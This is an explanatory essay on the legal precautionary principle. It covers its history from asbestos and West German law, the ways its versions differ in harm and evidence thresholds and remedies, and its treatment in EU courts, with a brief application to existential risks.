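# The precautionary principle in law and its application to catastrophic and existential risks from new technologies

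## What the principle says and the problem it answers

The precautionary principle is a rule for public decisions about threats that scientists suspect but have not proved. Its most common form bars governments from using scientific uncertainty about a serious threat as a reason to delay measures against it. Stronger versions require the government to act, or require whoever proposes an activity to show that it is safe. West German officials developed the principle in the 1970s, largely for air pollution, and it now appears in the European Union's treaties and in many international environmental agreements. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much it requires, and the disagreement gets harder to settle when the threat is an engineered pandemic or an advanced AI system that could kill a large part of humanity.

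### A century of asbestos

Defenders of the principle often start with asbestos, a fireproof mineral. Within twenty years of the opening of the Canadian mines in 1879, manufacturers were using it in over a hundred products. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs and that its particles looked like jagged glass under the microscope. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's history for the European Environment Agency, recounts that officials did very little about her warning for thirty years.

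A year after Deane's report, a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old patient who said that ten people were working in his room at the factory when he started, and that he was the only one still alive. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, adding that employers were said to take much more care over dust by then. Nobody checked the patient's account of the other deaths, and the inquiry left asbestos-related disease off its list of industrial diseases. That year a French inspector reported some 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Britain's Factory Department had investigated twice more by then, but found too little evidence to go further.

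The evidence came in 1930, when two government inspectors published a study of 363 asbestos workers. Nobody with less than four years in the job had asbestosis, the lung disease that asbestos dust causes. Of those with twenty years or more, 66% had it (probably an underestimate, since people too ill to work had already left). Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust rules the next year. They covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities brought two prosecutions under them in 37 years.

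The dust also turned out to cause cancer. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. A few months' exposure can cause it, typically about forty years later. Britain adopted a full ban in 1998, a century after Deane's report. At that time, asbestos was projected to cause 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the EU over the following 35 years.

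Some of this was bad faith, since the directors of the company that had commissioned Doll's study tried to suppress it. But waiting for proof would have gone badly even with honest directors, because asbestos diseases take ten to forty years to appear. A study can therefore measure only the effects of dust levels from decades ago. By the time it comes out, the factory is usually cleaner, and the owner can truthfully say that no one has shown present conditions to be harmful. Testing that claim takes another few decades, after which the owner can say the same about the conditions of that time. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". If regulators insist on proof of harm at current exposures, the proof always arrives too late to protect the workers who had those exposures.

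Under the precautionary principle, officials can act on reasonable grounds for suspicion and need not wait for proof.

Asbestos is a popular example, but a messy one. From 1930 the British government had proof of harm, at least for asbestosis, and the failure after that was in enforcement, which no principle about scientific uncertainty would have fixed. The argument for precaution has to rest on the years before 1930 and on the cancers, where it is fairly strong, because a serious effort to cut the dust to prevent asbestosis would also have cut the exposures behind cancers that nobody had yet connected with it. Precaution would have had drawbacks too, since asbestos insulation stopped fires. As late as 1967 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, argued that the material could save more lives than it could possibly endanger. That was badly wrong, but it is much easier to see now than it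 was in 1906.

### From the Vorsorgeprinzip to the treaties

The English name translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, where *Vorsorge* means roughly foresight or providing for the future. *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* traces the idea to a German legal tradition of the 1930s, but it became government policy in the 1970s. The Bundesregierung (1971), West Germany's federal government, sent parliament an environmental programme in October 1971, and a federal law on air pollution and noise, in force from April 1974, made precaution a binding aim. In a later report on that law, the Bundesregierung (1978) explained that precaution required environmental policy not only to ward off imminent dangers and clean up damage but also to protect natural resources and use them sparingly. That definition does not mention scientific uncertainty, which became central as German scientists and officials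 tried to work out why forests were dying and whether air pollution was to blame. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the principle as an explicit concept from that episode.

The principle spread beyond West Germany through conferences on protecting the North Sea. West Germany convened the first, for the coastal states, in 1984. At the second, in London, ministers accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances "even before a causal link has been established by absolutely clear scientific evidence" (Second International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea, *Ministerial Declaration*, 1987). The declaration also contains the phrase "the principle of precautionary action". These were political promises, but states later wrote many of the conferences' commitments into binding conventions, according to *North Sea Conferences*,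 an account by OSPAR, the commission that administers the treaty for the North-East Atlantic. Similar language also appeared in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987), the Rio Declaration, the climate convention and the European Union's Maastricht Treaty (all 1992), and treaties on genetically modified organisms (2000) and persistent pollutants (2001).

### Known dangers and suspected ones

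The precautionary principle filled a gap in German law. Until about the mid-1970s, the state's job was to avert *dangers*, a term from police law (Calliess 2024, *Planetary Boundaries, Precautionary Principle and "Climate Engineering" from a Legal Perspective*). To find a danger, an official needed facts from which ordinary experience allowed a prediction of damage with sufficient probability. The worse the damage, the less probability the official had to show, but a mere possibility was never enough. This test works well for familiar hazards such as a leaning wall. With a new chemical, there is no experience to draw on, so the official cannot establish the probability of damage. Legally, there is then no danger, and the state has no power to act. The precautionary principle lets the state act earlier, when some indications support the possibility of damage.

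Prevention deals with dangers that people already understand, and precaution with dangers they have grounds to suspect. The same hazard can pass from one to the other. In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee uses smoking as an example. In the 1950s and 1960s, governments could still have taken precautions against a likely cause of lung cancer. By the 1990s, they could only take preventive action against a known one.

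Underneath this lies a distinction between three states of knowledge, which everyday speech tends to lump together as "risk".

- **Risk**, in the technical sense, means that people know the possible outcomes and can put probabilities on them. Someone who bets on a roulette wheel faces a risk.
- **Uncertainty** means that they know the possible outcomes and cannot put meaningful probabilities on them. Someone about to eat a wild mushroom that they cannot identify knows it may be dinner or may be poison, and has no odds to go by.
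- **Ignorance** means that they do not even know all the outcomes. A family buying a can of hairspray in 1960 could not have worried that the propellant would damage the ozone layer, because no scientist proposed the mechanism until 1974.

One substance can fall under several of these headings at once. In 1931 the danger of asbestosis could be expressed in percentages, which made it a risk in roughly the technical sense, while mesothelioma from asbestos still fell under ignorance.

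It is less obvious how to take precautions against ignorance than against uncertainty. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* suggests looking for features of a technology that would make any surprise worse. Nobody could have predicted the ozone hole, but chemists knew from the start that the gases responsible were new to nature, would persist and would spread everywhere, so any harm would take many years to undo. Many harmless inventions are also new and hard to recall, so these features make a better case for monitoring or a slower rollout than for a ban.

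### The three parts of every version

People who argue about "the" precautionary principle are often arguing about different principles. The philosopher Neil Manson offered a way to sort them out in 2002 (the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* credits him together with Per Sandin, who published a similar analysis in 1999). On Manson's account every version has the same skeleton:

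*If an activity might cause harm at least as bad as H, and the evidence that it might is at least as strong as E, then decision-makers should apply remedy R.*

H is the harm threshold, E is the evidence threshold, and the remedy can be anything from a study to a prohibition. Different choices for these three elements produce different principles, sometimes drastically different ones.

Versions of the principle differ in how serious the threatened harm must be. The Rio Declaration covers threats of "serious or irreversible damage". The Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists drafted in 1998, covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, so it applies to far more activities.

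The evidence threshold fell between the 1987 and 1990 North Sea conferences. In 1987 the ministers wanted action especially where there was reason to assume that a substance was *likely* to harm marine life. In 1990 they promised to avoid "potentially damaging impacts", with no mention of likelihood. Both texts apply even where there is no scientific evidence "to prove a causal link", which critics have read as permission to regulate on no evidence. Gee replies that evidence can make a link plausible without proving it. He seems to be right about the grammar, but neither text specifies how much evidence is enough.

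The 1987 ministers chose two very different remedies in a single document. For toxic substances reaching the sea by river, they asked for the best available technology to cut emissions. For dumping at sea, they agreed that from 1989 no material should be dumped unless there was no practical alternative on land and it had been shown to the competent international bodies that the material posed no risk. The dumping rule shifts the burden of proof to those who want to dump, who must produce the evidence and may not dump if it is inconclusive. The river rule still lets a doubtful substance reach the sea, though in smaller amounts.

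In the British asbestos inquiry of 1906, the harm was serious enough to meet almost any threshold. The evidence was an inspector's report, a patient's story and whatever had reached London from France, which gave reasonable grounds for concern but was nowhere near proof of cause. A precautionary principle with a low evidence threshold and a ban as its remedy would have made the country give up its best fireproofing on the strength of a few anecdotes. With the same threshold and a modest remedy, such as better ventilation and a count of how many asbestos workers were dying, the inquiry could have acted at little cost and might well have had the 1930 result twenty years sooner.

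So the settings depend on one another, and how much evidence precaution needs depends on what measure the evidence is meant to justify. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill made this point in 1965, in a passage that Gee quotes. Hill was willing to restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, since little would be lost if the suspicion proved wrong, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel they disliked or give up cigarettes.

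*A Precautionary Tale* prefers Sandin's scheme, which has four parts (threat, uncertainty, action and command), to Manson's, which has three. The command part specifies whether the principle permits or requires action. Much of the dispute over weak and strong versions is about this distinction, which is easy to overlook in Manson's scheme because it is part of the remedy. Some philosophers also reject the if-then format and treat precaution as a guide to what to believe about a threat or as a procedure for reaching decisions. Most legal texts, however, fit the if-then format reasonably well.

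### Threats to humanity as a whole

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm to a large part of a country's or the world's population. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2013 as one that threatens to end intelligent life from Earth prematurely, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for a desirable future. Human extinction is the clearest example, but a collapse from which civilisation never recovered would also count.

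Existential risks meet the harm threshold in any treaty, but "serious or irreversible" sets only a minimum. The death of a lake and the death of everyone both meet it, and the wording gives no guidance on how much more the second should count. The drafters had pollution in mind, and they could rely on some things about pollution that are not true of existential risks.

Regulation often relies on learning from mistakes. Britain learned nearly everything it knows about asbestos from sick workers, by comparing those who had breathed a lot of dust with those who had breathed little. Calliess observes that trial and error is an acceptable way to regulate only where the damage is reversible. A global hazard also leaves no comparison group because, as the European Environment Agency notes, the planet is the only "experimental" model. Extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, whereas even a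 pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would leave survivors who could study it and change the rules.

Compensation would also be impossible after an existential catastrophe, because there would be no claimants and no courts. For smaller harms, money doesn't make up for lost health, but the prospect of paying it gives a company some reason to be careful beforehand. In 1994 Turner Brothers, the largest name in British asbestos, arranged to pay up to £1 billion in claims. Compensation fails well before extinction, however, since no firm can pay more than it and its insurers own. Pollution claims from the United States, many of them over asbestos, nearly brought down the Lloyd's of London insurance market in the early 1990s, even though asbestos killed people slowly, over decades.

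The likelihood of human extinction is also hard to estimate. Insurers can price house fires by counting past fires, but human extinction has never happened, so estimates have to come from theory, near misses or expert judgment, which leave room for wide disagreement. In the terms above, most existential threats from new technology involve uncertainty and a fair amount of ignorance. Under the old German rule about dangers, the probability required falls as the damage grows. For the worst possible damage, it drops towards zero, so far-fetched stories pass the test along with well-founded warnings. German law prevented this by holding that a mere possibility is never enough, but the precautionary principle lets a state act on a mere possibility if some indications support it.

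## How much the principle demands: weaker and stronger versions

Five texts come up in almost every argument about how strict the precautionary principle is. The oldest is the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982), a non-binding resolution that passed by 111 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions. Only the United States voted against it (Sands and Galizzi (2012), in *UN General Assembly Resolution 37/7 on a World Charter for Nature*). The United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is also non-binding, but its wording is the one other texts have followed most. The *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992) is a treaty, as is the *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000), which deals with genetically engineered organisms that cross borders. The fifth text, the Wingspread Statement, has no official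 standing. Its organisers published it with a fact sheet and commentaries (Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues (1998), in *The Precautionary Principle*).

| Text | Harm threshold | Evidence threshold | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter, paragraph 11(b) | "Significant risk to nature" | The activity is likely to pose the risk | Exhaustive examination first; no go-ahead while possible effects are "not fully understood" | Proponents must show that expected benefits outweigh potential damage |
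| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 | "Serious or irreversible damage" | A threat; no minimum stated | No postponing measures for lack of full certainty | Covers only "cost-effective" measures; states act "according to their capabilities" |
| Climate Convention, Article 3(3) | "Serious or irreversible damage" for the clause on uncertainty | A threat; no minimum stated | States should take precautionary measures, and should not postpone them for lack of full certainty | Measures should be cost-effective |
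| Cartagena Protocol, Articles 10(6) and 11(8) | "Potential adverse effects" on biodiversity, with human health also considered; no minimum severity | Too little information to know the extent of the effects | The importing state may still decide, and may refuse | Not in these articles; Article 26 allows some socio-economic considerations |
| Wingspread Statement | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Some causal links not fully established | Precautionary measures; burden of proof on the proponent; open process; study of alternatives | Not mentioned |

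The World Charter for Nature is less strict than its reputation suggests. Paragraph 11(b) says that activities "should not proceed" while their potential adverse effects are not fully understood, but it covers only activities that are likely to pose a significant risk. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), quotes only the end of the paragraph. Read alone, those words would stop nearly every activity, since effects are rarely fully understood. For activities that merely "may disturb nature", paragraph 11(c) calls for prior assessment and planning to minimize the damage.

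The Rio Declaration has the opposite problem, because its qualifications can leave the rule with little effect. "Cost-effective" is the most ambiguous of them. In the technical sense, a cost-effective measure is the cheapest way of reaching a safety level already chosen. A government could then reject a measure because another would do the same job for less, but not because the job is too expensive. In everyday speech "cost-effective" also means "worth the money", which would let the government reject the measure on either ground. The Climate Convention's phrase "global benefits at the lowest possible cost" leans towards the technical sense. Article 3(3) of the Convention also opens with a sentence, absent from Rio, which provides that states should take precautionary measures. This is more demanding than Rio, though it uses "should" where Rio uses "shall".

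### Five steps and one microbe

*The precautionary principle*, a study for the European Parliament (Bourguignon, 2015), sorts versions of the principle into three groups. In the minimal group, uncertainty does not justify inaction; in the median group, it justifies action; and in the maximal group, it makes regulation necessary until someone proves there is no hazard. The maximal group combines several demands that could be made independently, and separating them gives a scale of five steps.

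An invented case shows the differences. A firm has engineered a microbe that eats spilled oil and wants to release it on a slick near the coast. The regulator consults ten experts. Eight expect the microbe to starve once the oil is gone. Two suspect that it could find other food, spread along the coast and crowd out bacteria on which the local marine life depends. Nobody knows how to recall a microbe. (Two experts out of ten does not mean a 20% chance. The two may each think that spread is quite unlikely, and the eight may not have looked into it.)

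In the weakest version, *uncertainty is no excuse for inaction*. The Rio Declaration takes this form, as does legal scholar Richard Stewart's "nonpreclusion" principle, the mildest of four versions that Sunstein adopts from him. Sandin and colleagues read Rio as a rule about arguments that excludes one bad argument but leaves the decision open. The regulator therefore cannot turn down a trial in a sealed tank merely because the science is unsettled. It can still approve the release tomorrow because it finds the eight experts more convincing, the tank trial costs too much, or the oil is killing seabirds now.

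In the next stronger version, *uncertainty permits action*. The 1987 North Sea declaration, under which precaution "may require action" before proof, fits here. The difference from Rio matters to a regulator who needs legal authority before interfering with a business, though the two versions can sound alike. The regulator may refuse the release, attach conditions to it, or approve it without conditions. The firm cannot overturn a refusal or conditions just by pointing out that nobody has proved the microbe will spread.

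By its wording, the Cartagena Protocol also belongs on this step, although Sunstein counts it among the strong versions. Under Article 10(6), lack of scientific certainty "shall not prevent" the importing state from taking a decision to avoid or minimise harm, but the state is not obliged to refuse the import. The surrounding articles give a cautious state a great deal of power. Its failure to respond does not count as consent, and it can require the exporter to carry out the risk assessment and pay for it. One state can therefore adopt a strict regime while its neighbour admits the same organism.

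The protocol's definitions cover the oil-eating microbe because they include any organism, even a virus, with a new, engineered combination of genes. But only a country that the firm asks to import the microbe can rely on Article 10(6). If the firm releases the microbe in its home waters, the protocol requires the home state to take appropriate measures to prevent accidental spread across borders, and to warn neighbouring states if a release may lead to a spread that is likely to do them significant harm.

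On the middle step, *uncertainty requires action*. The first half of the Wingspread Statement belongs here, as does the definition that a UNESCO ethics commission proposed in 2005, under which "actions shall be taken" against morally unacceptable harm that is scientifically plausible but uncertain. If the two experts' suspicion is plausible enough to count, the regulator can no longer approve the microbe without taking precautions, but it can choose which ones. It could require a tank trial, monitoring along the shore, or a genetic switch that kills the microbe when the oil runs out. Another of Stewart's versions would add a margin of safety by keeping an activity well below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. That works for a chemical but does little for a microbe, because a small dose soon multiplies into a large one.

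At the fourth step, *the proponent must prove safety*. The firm must now run the tank trial, and inconclusive results count against it. The second half of the Wingspread Statement makes this demand but does not specify what happens if the proponent fails. Under Stewart's "best available technology" version, a firm that cannot show "no appreciable risk" may go ahead if it uses the best safeguards available. The firm could then release the microbe into the sea if it installed the genetic switch and put floating barriers around the slick.

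On the top step, *the activity may not start until the proponent has proved it safe*. Stewart calls this the prohibitory version, and the 1987 North Sea rule on dumping was an early example. In 2002 Brent Blackwelder, president of the campaign group Friends of the Earth, told a US Senate subcommittee that the principle bars a risky activity until science shows that the damage will not occur. A conference of European marine campaigners went further, saying that where the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety should stop the activity. Under that wording, the two experts have a veto. The ban may also block evidence that could lift it, because the firm is allowed to work only in sealed tanks, and tank tests cannot fully show how the microbe would behave in the open sea.

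The World Charter's strictest requirement applies only if the microbe is "likely to pose a significant risk". It is unclear whether two worried experts out of ten would meet that test. The firm would argue that most of the experts expect no spread at all, and the fishing villages would answer that even a modest chance of permanent damage is a significant risk. If the firm wins that argument, the Charter requires only an assessment and careful planning.

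How strict the two strongest versions are depends mostly on what counts as proof. If the firm only has to convince a majority of the experts, it has already done so, and even the prohibitory version allows it to release the microbe. But no experiment will ever be enough if the firm has to rule out any possibility of spread.

The philosopher Daniel Steel uses the mildest version as a "meta" principle for choosing among the others, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A regulator first sets a safety target, then looks for the lowest evidence threshold at which the resulting rule is consistent, meaning that it does not forbid the precaution it recommends. Among the precautions that pass, the regulator chooses the cheapest. Suppose the target is no lasting damage to the coast. A rule triggered by any conceivable harm would forbid the microbe, but also the chemicals that a clean-up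 crew would otherwise spray on the oil. The regulator therefore raises the evidence threshold until the rule no longer forbids the precaution it recommends. If the two experts' suspicion still meets the threshold, and a tank trial is the cheapest precaution that meets the target, the rule calls for a tank trial.

### Too weak to matter, or too strong to work

Sunstein calls the weak versions a truism. Reasonable people buy smoke detectors without proof of a fire, and sensible governments act against terrorists without waiting for certainty.

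People do demand certainty, though. Sunstein cites a 1998 survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps on global warming "until we are sure" that it is really a problem. He adds that well-organised private groups exploit this attitude, so he thinks the truism is worth stating. Government bodies have used similar reasoning. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental impact statements for nuclear facilities because it could not quantify the risk. A rule that bars this reasoning has some content. Steel goes further, arguing that if uncertainty may not hold up a decision, regulators need methods that work without reliable probabilities, which counts against some conventional cost-benefit analysis. Many economists would dispute that, so the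 rule is hardly trivial.

The better complaint against the weak version is that officials can easily evade it. An official who wants to delay can give a reason other than uncertainty, and Rio's cost clause provides one. Sunstein would give the weak version more substance with a sliding scale much like Bradford Hill's. Weak evidence of harm would call for more research, somewhat stronger evidence for a duty to tell the public, and still stronger evidence for regulation. In the microbe case, an official would then have to state how strong the two experts' evidence is, a requirement that is harder to evade than a general instruction not to use uncertainty as an excuse.

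Critics of the strong version point out that nobody can prove anything absolutely safe. If every doubt counts, the principle applies to every activity, and society loses useful products and whatever it would have learned from them. Sunstein goes further and argues that a strong principle also forbids inaction.

Defenders reply that the law already applies the strong version to some products. Raffensperger and colleagues point out that drug makers must show a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Pesticide makers in the European Union also need approval in advance, under a regulation that Bourguignon lists among the laws that recognise the precautionary principle. These rules have not stopped the sale of medicines or pesticides, because regulators require evidence that meets a set standard, not certainty.

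Another argument for putting the burden of proof on manufacturers is that it gives them a reason to test their products, which only they can do cheaply. A company whose product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise has little reason to test it, since the results can only count against it. Joel Tickner, one of the Wingspread organisers, cited a finding by the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, that even basic toxicity screening data did not exist for 71% of some 3,000 chemicals that industry produced in large volumes. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri would divide the burden, so that opponents must first present some evidence of serious harm and the proponent must then supply data to win approval.

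Drug approval shows that the burden of proof can lie with the proponent, but it is weaker support for the full Wingspread programme, which calls for a precautionary approach to "all human endeavors". A drug company can test a compound on animals, then on a few dozen volunteers, then on thousands, and stop at the first bad sign. Regulators also weigh the benefit to the patient, which the prohibitory version leaves out. The proponent has no comparable way to meet the burden when no small, reversible trial exists, as with a microbe that breeds in the sea. A main disagreement between the two sides is whether that is a reason to lighten the burden or to forbid the activity.

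### A rule for acting, for believing or for deciding

Some of the quarrel comes from people assigning the principle different jobs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three.

The principle can guide the choice of action, as it did at each step of the microbe case. A moderate example is the philosopher David Resnik's version, which calls for reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. A threat is plausible in Resnik's sense if there are scientific arguments for it, such as a known mechanism or a similar case, even when the harm seems very unlikely. The two experts would therefore have to explain what the microbe could eat after the oil, but they would not have to estimate how likely the harm is.

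The principle can also set standards of evidence. Scientists normally try hardest to avoid false positives, which are reports of effects that don't exist. Advocates of a precautionary standard argue that regulators should instead prefer false alarms, because clearing a harmful substance does more damage than temporarily delaying a harmless one. The philosophers John Harris and Søren Holm object that giving extra weight to evidence of harm will distort what people believe, and that bad beliefs also do damage. A common answer is that regulators can adopt a cautious working assumption until better data arrive, without changing what they believe. Toxicologists do this when they set a limit for humans by dividing a dose that proved acceptable in animals, usually by 100, even though they don't believe humans are exactly 100 times as sensitive.

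The principle can instead set procedure, governing who gets a hearing, who does the tests, and which alternatives the regulator must examine before deciding. Much of the Wingspread Statement is procedural, including its demand for an "open, informed and democratic" process that involves the people affected. A procedural rule would require the regulator to hear the fishing villages and compare the microbe with booms, skimmers and doing nothing, but it would not dictate the decision. Sandin worries that such requirements are a varied collection that soon blends into general good administration, leaving no distinct principle.

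The three jobs attract different criticisms. The charge that precaution is unscientific applies to the standards of evidence, not to a rule about who attends the hearing. The charge that it gives no guidance is serious for a rule of action but irrelevant to a procedure, which isn't meant to determine the decision. Caution can also accumulate unnoticed. If the scientists assume that the microbe will spread, and the officials then apply a rule that bans release on mere suspicion, the regulator has been cautious twice without anyone deciding how cautious to be overall. Sunstein makes a related point that margins of safety can add up until they push people towards a more dangerous substitute.

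### "Principle" and "approach"

The Rio Declaration and the Cartagena Protocol use the term "precautionary approach", while the European Union's treaties use "precautionary principle". American officials have insisted on the difference. One of them, John Graham, said in 2002 that the US government supported precautionary approaches but recognised no universal precautionary principle, which it considered mythical, "like a unicorn". An American statement of the case in The Globalist's *Risk and Precaution* gives as reasons that Sandin had counted 19 versions of the supposed principle and that established ways of being careful already existed in economics and decision theory.

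Whether precaution is called a "principle" or an "approach" could have legal consequences. Bourguignon explains that a "general principle of law" is an unwritten rule that courts apply as a source of law and rank above written rules. If precaution had that standing internationally, it might bind a country that had never signed a treaty containing it. An "approach" sounds more like a policy, which a government can adopt for fisheries but not for food. The European Commission maintains that precaution has become a "full-fledged and general principle of international law", while some lawyers regard it as a non-binding political guideline.

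Whether a text says "principle" or "approach" is a poor guide to how strict it is. The Wingspread Statement, one of the strongest well-known versions, uses both terms, and the organisers' fact sheet describes the principle as "essentially an approach, a way of thinking". A government's preferred term is also a poor guide to its conduct. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, found that neither side was consistently more precautionary. Europe was stricter about hormones in beef, while the United States, which rejected the principle, was stricter about mad cow disease in beef and donated blood.

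## The principle in European Union law

Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two founding treaties, bases EU environmental policy on the precautionary principle but does not define it. Article 191(3) requires the EU's institutions to take account of the available scientific data and of the potential benefits and costs of acting or not acting. The treaty therefore at least rules out versions of the principle that ignore costs.

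The General Food Law, a 2002 regulation, contains the closest thing to a definition of the precautionary principle in EU legislation. Leonelli quotes it in full in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*. Article 7(1) applies where officials have assessed the available information and found a possibility of harm to health, "but scientific uncertainty persists". They may then adopt provisional measures while they wait for the data needed for a full assessment. In Manson's terms, the harm threshold is any harmful effect on health, the evidence threshold is a possibility of harm identified in an assessment, and the remedy is a provisional measure. Because the verb is "may", the article permits action without requiring it.

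### From the environment to health

The treaty mentions the principle only in its provisions on the environment. The courts extended it to health, starting with a case about British beef. By 1996 a group of people in Britain had fallen ill with a fatal brain disease, most likely from exposure to cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease, though nobody had direct evidence of a link. The European Commission, the EU's executive, banned exports of British beef, and the United Kingdom sued.

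In May 1998 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the ban. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) quotes the central passage, in which the judges wrote that institutions need not wait "until the reality and seriousness of those risks become fully apparent". They based this on the treaty, which lists human health among the aims of environmental policy and requires every other EU policy to take environmental protection into account. They did not use the phrase "precautionary principle".

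The Court of First Instance (now the General Court), a lower EU court, completed the principle's extension in *Artegodan* (2002), a case about appetite suppressants. *Fact or Fiction?* (Paulini, 2020) reports that the court concluded that the principle covers health, consumer safety and the environment in all EU policies, and that it can be defined as a "general principle of Community law". People can therefore invoke it against EU legislation as well as officials' decisions.

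### The Commission's procedure

The Commission issued its Communication on the precautionary principle in February 2000, partly to answer the charge that precaution was disguised protectionism. The Communication is guidance and cannot change the treaty, but the courts hold institutions to their own published guidelines. The Communication describes precaution as a procedure in which scientists and politicians have separate roles.

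The process begins with scientists, who identify the possible harm and then evaluate it as completely as the data allow. They determine what the hazard is, how its effect varies with the dose, who will be exposed, and how likely and how severe the harm would be. They also report what they do not know. Officials should take a warning into account even if only a minority of scientists support it, provided that the minority is credible and reputable.

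The Commission distinguishes the precautionary principle from the ordinary caution that scientists build into their estimates, such as the safety factors in limits for chemicals. The principle applies afterwards, when the data are too poor for such methods or leave too much doubt. The Commission acknowledges in an annex that a series of worst-case assumptions will exaggerate the risk. Officials can correct for that only if the scientists disclose the margins they used.

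Politicians then decide whether the risk is acceptable, which the Communication calls "an eminently political responsibility". They may decide to do nothing, to pay for research, to warn the public or to legislate. If they do adopt measures, these have to pass six tests:

- Proportionality requires a measure that fits the chosen level of protection. Officials must consider less restrictive ways of reaching the same level, and they may not aim at zero risk. A total ban is sometimes excessive and sometimes the only possible response.
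- Non-discrimination requires like treatment of like cases, wherever a product comes from.
- Consistency requires measures similar in scope and nature to those already taken in comparable fields where the data are complete.
- An examination of costs and benefits has to compare action with inaction, in the short and the long term. It includes an economic analysis where this is feasible, but health carries more weight than economic considerations.
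- Review means that officials reconsider the measure as the science develops. The measure stays in force while the data remain inconclusive and the risk remains unacceptable, with no fixed time limit.
- The measure should be capable of assigning responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

The proportionality test is less strict than it sounds, because officials choose the level of protection against which the courts judge a measure. A government that tolerates very little risk can justify very strict rules. In the microbe case, a regulator willing to accept some temporary disturbance of the shore would have to consider a monitored trial before a ban, while one that had decided to accept no lasting change might be able to go straight to the ban.

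Under the Communication, manufacturers bear the burden of proof for products that need approval before sale, such as medicines, pesticides and food additives. For other products, officials may shift the burden to the manufacturer case by case, but the Commission rejects a general rule requiring this.

When harms take as long to appear as those of asbestos, the Commission wants officials to consider their long-term effects in deciding whether quick action is proportionate.

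### Pfizer and the antibiotic in animal feed

The leading case on how much evidence the principle requires is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, which the Court of First Instance decided in September 2002. It concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Pfizer was the world's only producer. Virginiamycin belongs to the streptogramins, a class of antibiotics that doctors also use against human infections. The fear was that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to it and pass that resistance to bacteria in people.

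Segnana (2002) recounts the history in *The Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the judgment. Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed based on a report by its veterinary laboratory. The report said there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors were not yet using streptogramins, but warned that this could change. The Commission then asked the EU's Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition for its opinion. In July 1998 the committee concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. It added that a full risk assessment would have to wait for figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people.

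Within a week or so Denmark produced a new study, on live rats, with further evidence that resistance could be transferred. The committee replied only that this "did not bring new information to the subject". In December the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from feed throughout the EU. It called the ban an interim measure that it could reconsider after further research.

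Pfizer argued that the Council had overruled its own expert committee. The court replied that the committee's role was to advise. Its members had scientific standing but no democratic mandate, and "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority". The Council could therefore depart from the committee's opinion, but only for reasons of a scientific level at least equal to that of the opinion. The court found that the Council had met this condition, partly because it had relied on much of the committee's analysis and disagreed mainly about what to do.

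The rat study posed a harder problem because the committee had never given a proper opinion on it. The court said that institutions may act without such an opinion only in exceptional circumstances. It found such circumstances here because the earlier opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's own comments had given the Council enough information to weigh the study. In the parallel *Alpharma* case, about another of the banned antibiotics, the Commission had not consulted the committee about that drug. The court upheld that ban too, on the basis of opinions about the related antibiotics and reports from other bodies.

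Under paragraph 142 of the judgment, a risk assessment need not prove conclusively that the risk is real or that its effects would be serious. Under paragraph 143, however, a measure may not rest on a "purely hypothetical" approach to risk, founded on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". The data available at the time must adequately support the suspicion of a risk.

Pfizer also disputed the harm, arguing that Danish hospitals had treated the relevant infections successfully, that new antibiotics were coming, and that resistant bacteria endangered only patients with weak immune systems. The court answered that resistance was a worldwide problem and "virtually irreversible", that doctors need several antibiotics to choose from, and that protecting the most vulnerable patients is a legitimate aim.

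A threat can therefore meet the *Pfizer* test before it has harmed anyone. The Council had studies of one link in the causal chain, the transfer of resistance, and a reasonable argument about what harm might follow. The judgment also lets officials tolerate less risk when the harm would be severe, irreversible or delayed. But the minimum scientific evidence required stays the same however severe the harm, and the court did not quantify it. That minimum would be easier to meet for an engineered virus whose spread researchers have tested in animals than for a catastrophe that experts infer from theory alone.

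### A licence, a limit and a duty

In *Pfizer* the precautionary principle protected an institution that wanted to act, and it did so again in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (C-499/18 P). In 2013 the Commission had restricted three neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides, because of the danger to bees. Bayer lost in the General Court in 2018 and again on appeal in 2021. The Court of Justice accepted that inconclusive studies can justify restrictions if real harm remains likely should the risk materialise.

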